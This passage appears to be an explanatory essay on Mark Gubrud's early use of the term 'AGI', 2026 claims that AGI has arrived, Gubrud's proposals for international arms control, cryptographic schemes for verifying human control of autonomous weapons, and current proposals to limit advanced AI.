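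The book was probably printed later than 2005, the year Goertzel remembers and most accounts repeat. Springer's copyright notice is dated 2007, and IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* also gives 2007 as the year he popularized the term.

The group learned of Gubrud's paper in the mid-2000s, according to Levy. In 2011 Goertzel wrote that "someone" had brought it to his attention, but in 2020 he remembered Gubrud coming up to him after the book appeared. He may have merged a message from somebody else with a later meeting with Gubrud, but it is not possible to tell from the surviving accounts.

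Gubrud and Goertzel met at the second AGI conference in March 2009, the date given in its proceedings. WIRED puts the meeting in 2006 and Goertzel's blog post puts it in 2010, but Goertzel told MIRI that they met at AGI-09 in Washington, and the 2010 conference was in Switzerland. WIRED's date may come from a workshop that Goertzel's circle held in Maryland in 2006, before the regular conferences began.

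Goertzel also told MIRI that Gubrud had used the term "in passing", which understates its importance in the paper. Gubrud uses the phrase only a handful of times, but he defines it carefully, and the abstract of *Nanotechnology and International Security* lists it with assemblers as one of the two technologies that the Pentagon had failed to take into account.

Someone else may have used the phrase before Gubrud. In 2011 Goertzel asked his readers for earlier examples, and in 2020 he joked that he was waiting for a Russian to turn up with a paper from 1953. Wiktionary's entry for the phrase traces it to Gubrud "as early as 1997". Merriam-Webster dates the first known use to 1989 but doesn't cite the text, so readers can't check what the phrase meant there. Gubrud's is the earliest known use that anyone can read. Levy's profile made him widely known for it, long after he had turned to campaigning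 against autonomous weapons.

### "AGI has arrived"

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but that users could decide for themselves, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. AGI had once been a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Brockman now called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), who quoted his remarks in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

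Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further, declaring that AGI had arrived, Revell (2026) reported on September 8 in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. As that headline implies, Huang has a commercial interest in the claim. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors, the kind of chip Nvidia sells.

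AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Gubrud did provide a definition, and Astra does well on the part about acquiring and using general knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 puts a program in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent on it with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. It also scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test.

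There is much less evidence that Astra could work in "essentially any phase" of industry and war. It can lay out a circuit board, and OpenAI rates it as potentially able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step guidance, which has obvious military uses. But it scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line tasks. Neither test involves running a mine or planning a battle.

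The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the abilities of other systems. Its example is the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed proof and reported that a stronger internal model had produced it, while Astra had formalized and verified it. The distinction matters for judging Astra, but much less for Gubrud's argument, since a state could use both models.

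Today's AI researchers also judge AGI by different criteria than Gubrud did. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived when machines mastered language, because users could then ask them to do an open-ended range of things. That would be too early for Gubrud, who required machines to do the work well enough to replace people. The AI researcher Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, but Gubrud's definition does not depend on how a system learned its job. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. For Gubrud, that would be enough in any job that required no such spark. His test would be whether a government could equip and direct an army with hardly anyone working for it, which no government has shown it can do.

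## What international control did Gubrud propose, and what has become of it?

Gubrud wanted governments to agree on controls before any of them could build an army that hardly needed people. Near the end of *Nanotechnology and International Security* he made five proposals:

- States would promise not to mass-produce weapons with the new technology and not to prepare the facilities for doing so. Each would let its treaty partners monitor its territory.
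- A global treaty would ban placing or testing destructive devices in orbit, and would forbid weapons on the ground to target objects in space.
- States would settle the law of the sea and of outer space before anyone had the means to exploit their resources on a large scale.
- The nuclear powers would finish disarming.
- In the long run, states would replace their separate defenses with "an integrated international security system".

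Gubrud proposed that countries agree on common laws and norms while keeping their own local ones. He did not want a world government, because it could turn into a global tyranny. He did not explain who would command the system's forces, or how it would deal with a member that secretly armed itself.

### Watching for masses of weapons

The parties to any such agreement need a way to verify that the others are keeping it. Gubrud knew people would dismiss a ban on assembler-made weapons as impossible to verify. He replied that the greatest threat was the sheer mass of weapons a country could produce, and that monitors inside the country could tell whether it was producing them.

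Gubrud wanted the monitors in place early, while states would only have to refrain from an arms race. Once in a race, they would have to stop, admit their rivals' inspectors and scrap weapons they were relying on. But he thought arms control had no natural supporters except a public that fears war, and that the public is least afraid in quiet times, when agreement would be easiest.

Fast replication leaves monitors little time. If the machines double every fifteen minutes and monitors first notice a buildup at a thousand tonnes, it will reach a billion tonnes after twenty more doublings, or five hours. That is presumably why Gubrud also wanted to forbid preparations. He expected early assemblers to need vats of fluid, special raw materials and a lot of energy, all of which inspectors could look for. Later ones would take materials from their surroundings and build the facilities they needed,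 so inspecting factories would become less useful as the technology improved. Energy might remain the best thing to watch, since no country could reach a billion tonnes within hours on its existing power supply.

Gubrud admitted that monitoring would last only as long as states refrained from using force, and that even a threat of force might make them abandon a weak agreement in a crisis. This is a serious weakness, because states would need monitoring most in a crisis. A government that expels inspectors also gives its rivals a reason to start building immediately.

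Gubrud's call for nuclear disarmament conflicts with his argument that nuclear weapons would protect countries that fell behind. He saw this, but in 1997 the nuclear powers had no dispute serious enough to lead to war, and he thought it inexcusable to go on exposing people to annihilation. If the powers disarmed and the monitoring then failed, the first country with assemblers could attack without fearing a nuclear reply. It would be safer to finish disarming only after the monitoring had been shown to work, but Gubrud did not make this a condition.

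The monitoring Gubrud proposed would not reveal a secret lead in AI, because it covers only hardware. A government with better AI could use it to design weapons and plan a campaign without breaking its promise, and start production only when it was ready to strike.

### Space, the seabed and nuclear arsenals since 1997

Gubrud considered the space treaty the most important new step. The United States had just tested a ground-based laser against a satellite, and he called the test appalling. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already banned weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but no treaty has extended the ban to other weapons. China, the United States, India and Russia have each destroyed one of their own satellites since 1997, and in 2025 the American government ordered work on missile interceptors based in orbit.

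States have come close to the quarrel he predicted at sea. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals of the deep seabed beyond national waters are the common heritage of mankind, and an international authority licenses mining. The United States never ratified the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to speed up American licenses for mining there. The nuclear powers have cut their combined arsenals by more than half since 1997, to roughly 12,000 warheads, but New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

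### How arms-control writers used the paper

Gubrud's most important reader in arms control was probably Jürgen Altmann, a physicist and peace researcher in Dortmund. In *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), Altmann devoted a section to the 1997 paper and relied on it for much of his account of how molecular manufacturing would affect military stability. He also credited Gubrud with identifying a third kind of instability, "early advantage instability", in which a state that starts production slightly sooner gains a decisive lead.

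Altmann found dangers almost everywhere in molecular manufacturing, but he thought it too early to design limits for a technology that nobody knew how to build. He expected inspectors would need as much access to armed forces as regulators have to civilian businesses, and he doubted states would grant it while they relied on those forces for their security. He therefore recommended further study. For technologies closer to use, he proposed specific bans, many based on size because inspectors can check it largely by looking. They included bans on missiles below a limit of 20 to 50 centimeters and self-contained sensors below 3 to 5 centimeters.

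The paper also had some influence in Washington. Altmann writes that Petersen and Egan echoed Gubrud's warnings of instability in a 2002 article for the Pentagon's National Defense University. The same year, in *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction*, Sean Howard proposed an "Inner Space Treaty" that adapted the wording of the Outer Space Treaty to atoms and molecules. Unlike Gubrud, Howard started from the fears of Drexler, Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy that self-copying devices might escape or fall into the hands of terrorists. Altmann objected that rocket launches are visible from thousands of kilometers away, while work on atoms and molecules goes on in laboratories everywhere.

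The Foresight Institute had rejected treaties on molecular manufacturing in its 2000 guidelines, arguing that a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. Altmann replied that no arms treaty could pass that test. He thought the sensible question was whether undetected cheating would be more dangerous than having no limits at all. His answer works well for tanks but less well for assemblers, because an inspector who misses a gram of them may have missed a whole arsenal rather than a single weapon. Altmann himself wrote that even small loopholes could undermine limits on this technology.

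Gubrud also wanted other regions to copy the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, under which states limited their tanks, artillery and aircraft and inspected one another's bases. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), he described that treaty as defunct. Russia had withdrawn in 2023, during its war against Ukraine. Gubrud had expected such arrangements to end in much this way.

### From nanotechnology to autonomous weapons

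In 2006 Altmann also proposed banning all reusable, armed, uncrewed vehicles, even remotely controlled ones, because a software change could let them attack on their own. To comply at the time, the United States would mainly have had to remove the missiles from its Predator drones. By 2024 about 40 countries had armed drones, and Altmann accepted that they would not give them up. He still thought it possible to ban autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

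In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, Gubrud traces his concern about autonomous weapons to 1988, when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. He blamed both the crew's error and their reliance on complex automated systems under time pressure. He was then an intern at the Federation of American Scientists, working on proposals for nanotechnology arms control, and one of his first ideas was to forbid machines to decide to kill. He recalls that people mostly stared when he talked about banning killer robots. His 1997 proposals do not include the idea.

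His main argument is that autonomous weapons threaten stability. In several Cold War false alarms, one or a few people averted disaster by choosing not to take the next step. Networks of autonomous weapons, designed in secret by hostile teams, might react to each other in ways nobody intended and start fighting before anyone could sort out a false alarm. This is the crisis instability described in the 1997 paper, but it requires only machines that act faster than people can intervene, not assemblers or AGI.

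Defenders of these weapons reply that a machine might spare civilians whom a frightened soldier would shoot. Gubrud grants that this could happen, but thinks the harm from the arms race would outweigh any benefit. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, suggested negotiating "rules of the road" and keeping people in the networks as a safeguard. Gubrud doubted that states unable to agree on a simple ban would agree on something more complicated. His objection isn't convincing, because states often accept rules of conduct more readily than bans. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should behave near each other without having to give up any ships.

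The campaign against killer robots gave Gubrud the public support that nanotechnology arms control had lacked. In a 2013 poll, Americans opposed autonomous weapons by two to one. In *Stopping killer robots*, Gubrud (2014) argued that the major powers would not seriously consider a ban without substantial pressure from civil society. The Pentagon had issued a policy in 2012 that called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Gubrud read it as permission to develop the weapons, since it did not define the appropriate level.

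### Proving that a person gave the order

The same drone can attack on a person's command or on its own, and the difference may lie entirely in its software. Armed forces are unlikely to let foreign inspectors read that software, and they could load a new version after the inspectors left. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, therefore proposed checking the attack instead of the weapon. A state would show afterwards that a person had chosen the target and given the order. The scheme works as follows:

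1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The operator and the commander identify themselves with personal keys, without which the weapon won't work.
2. A computer turns the part of the record around the order into a hash, a short code. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
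3. A tamper-proof "glass box", whose hardware and software are public, stores the hash with the time of the order. The state keeps the record itself.
4. The station sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fired. The order has to come before the shot, and the station's code shows that the weapon was in contact with it.
5. Inspectors from an international treaty organization regularly collect the codes, which tell them nothing about the military operation.
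6. If someone later suspects that a weapon acted alone, the organization asks the state for the record and computes the hash again. A match shows that nobody has altered the record since the attack.

In 2024 Altmann added that the organization could pick attacks to check at random. It would wait, perhaps for months, until the records were no longer useful to an enemy. Suspicious signs would include reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could steer. He thought the extra equipment would cost very little compared with the weapons, but he wanted researchers to study systematically how a state might cheat.

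Someone could cheat by faking the record from the start. A matching hash proves that the record is unchanged, but a computer could have chosen the target and sent the command while an operator sat with both hands on the controls. An operator might also approve whatever the computer suggests. Gubrud and Altmann tried to prevent this by requiring that commanders have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment. The glass boxes alone cannot show whether a commander judged the target independently.

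The delay matters more for Gubrud's original concern. A government that fears losing its fleet in the first minutes of a war gains little from knowing that inspectors could prove the attack illegal a year later. Gubrud and Altmann considered their measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and lesser military targets, but thought strategic weapons might need stronger measures. They also expected that a state would have to test powerful autonomous weapons on a scale that is hard to hide. Such testing would help expose a large program, but not a late software change to weapons the state already had.

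The scheme attracted little attention. Gubrud acknowledged this in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014), when diplomats in Geneva were starting to ask the same question. Altmann was still trying to make the scheme known ten years later.

### The Geneva talks in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At its review conference in November 2026, many states wanted to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

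Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that by the final night, supporters of a treaty had repeatedly weakened the draft to win over Russia and the United States. Under the draft as it still stood at about two on Saturday morning, states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. The conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Løvold favors a treaty and blames both powers, but in his account it was Russia that held out at the end. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

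Løvold wants the supporters to continue elsewhere. Governments did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and their treaties made both weapons less acceptable. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons might protect many civilians, but it would not bind the powers whose rivalry worried Gubrud.

### Limits on advanced AI

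Proposals to limit AI itself face the problem that inspectors cannot easily judge software. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agreement would cap the computation used to train an AI system, and inspectors would track specialized AI chips. Chips are much easier to monitor than programs because few factories can make the best ones and large data centers use a lot of electricity. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so the draft would also ban some research, though research is much harder to detect. The institute conceded that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

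Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang rely more on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps first with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, by bombing data centers. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and expect the threat to discourage anyone from trying.

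Like Gubrud, they think that rivals will not wait while one state pulls ahead. But Gubrud considered this urge to act first the main danger, while they want to use it to keep the peace. Their approach depends on rivals noticing a dangerous project in time, being able to stop it, and doing so without starting a war. Noticing it in time is hard if the decisive advance is a better method rather than a larger data center. The threats could also make monitoring harder, since a government that fears an attack on its data centers has good reason to hide them.

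Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that states do not have to race. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it is confident that the other will too, because a race could end in war or in AI that nobody controls. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If Katzke and Futerman are right, good verification could be enough to stop a race. That supports Gubrud's emphasis on monitoring, although their argument also requires governments to take the shared dangers as seriously as the prospect of winning.

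In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh questions whether the United States and China are in a race to superintelligence. He finds little evidence that the Chinese government is pursuing such a race, and warns that American talk of one could help create it. Gubrud also expected fear of a rival's lead to set off a race. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China, the two governments may still have some time to set up controls before a confrontation, when Gubrud thought it would be easiest.
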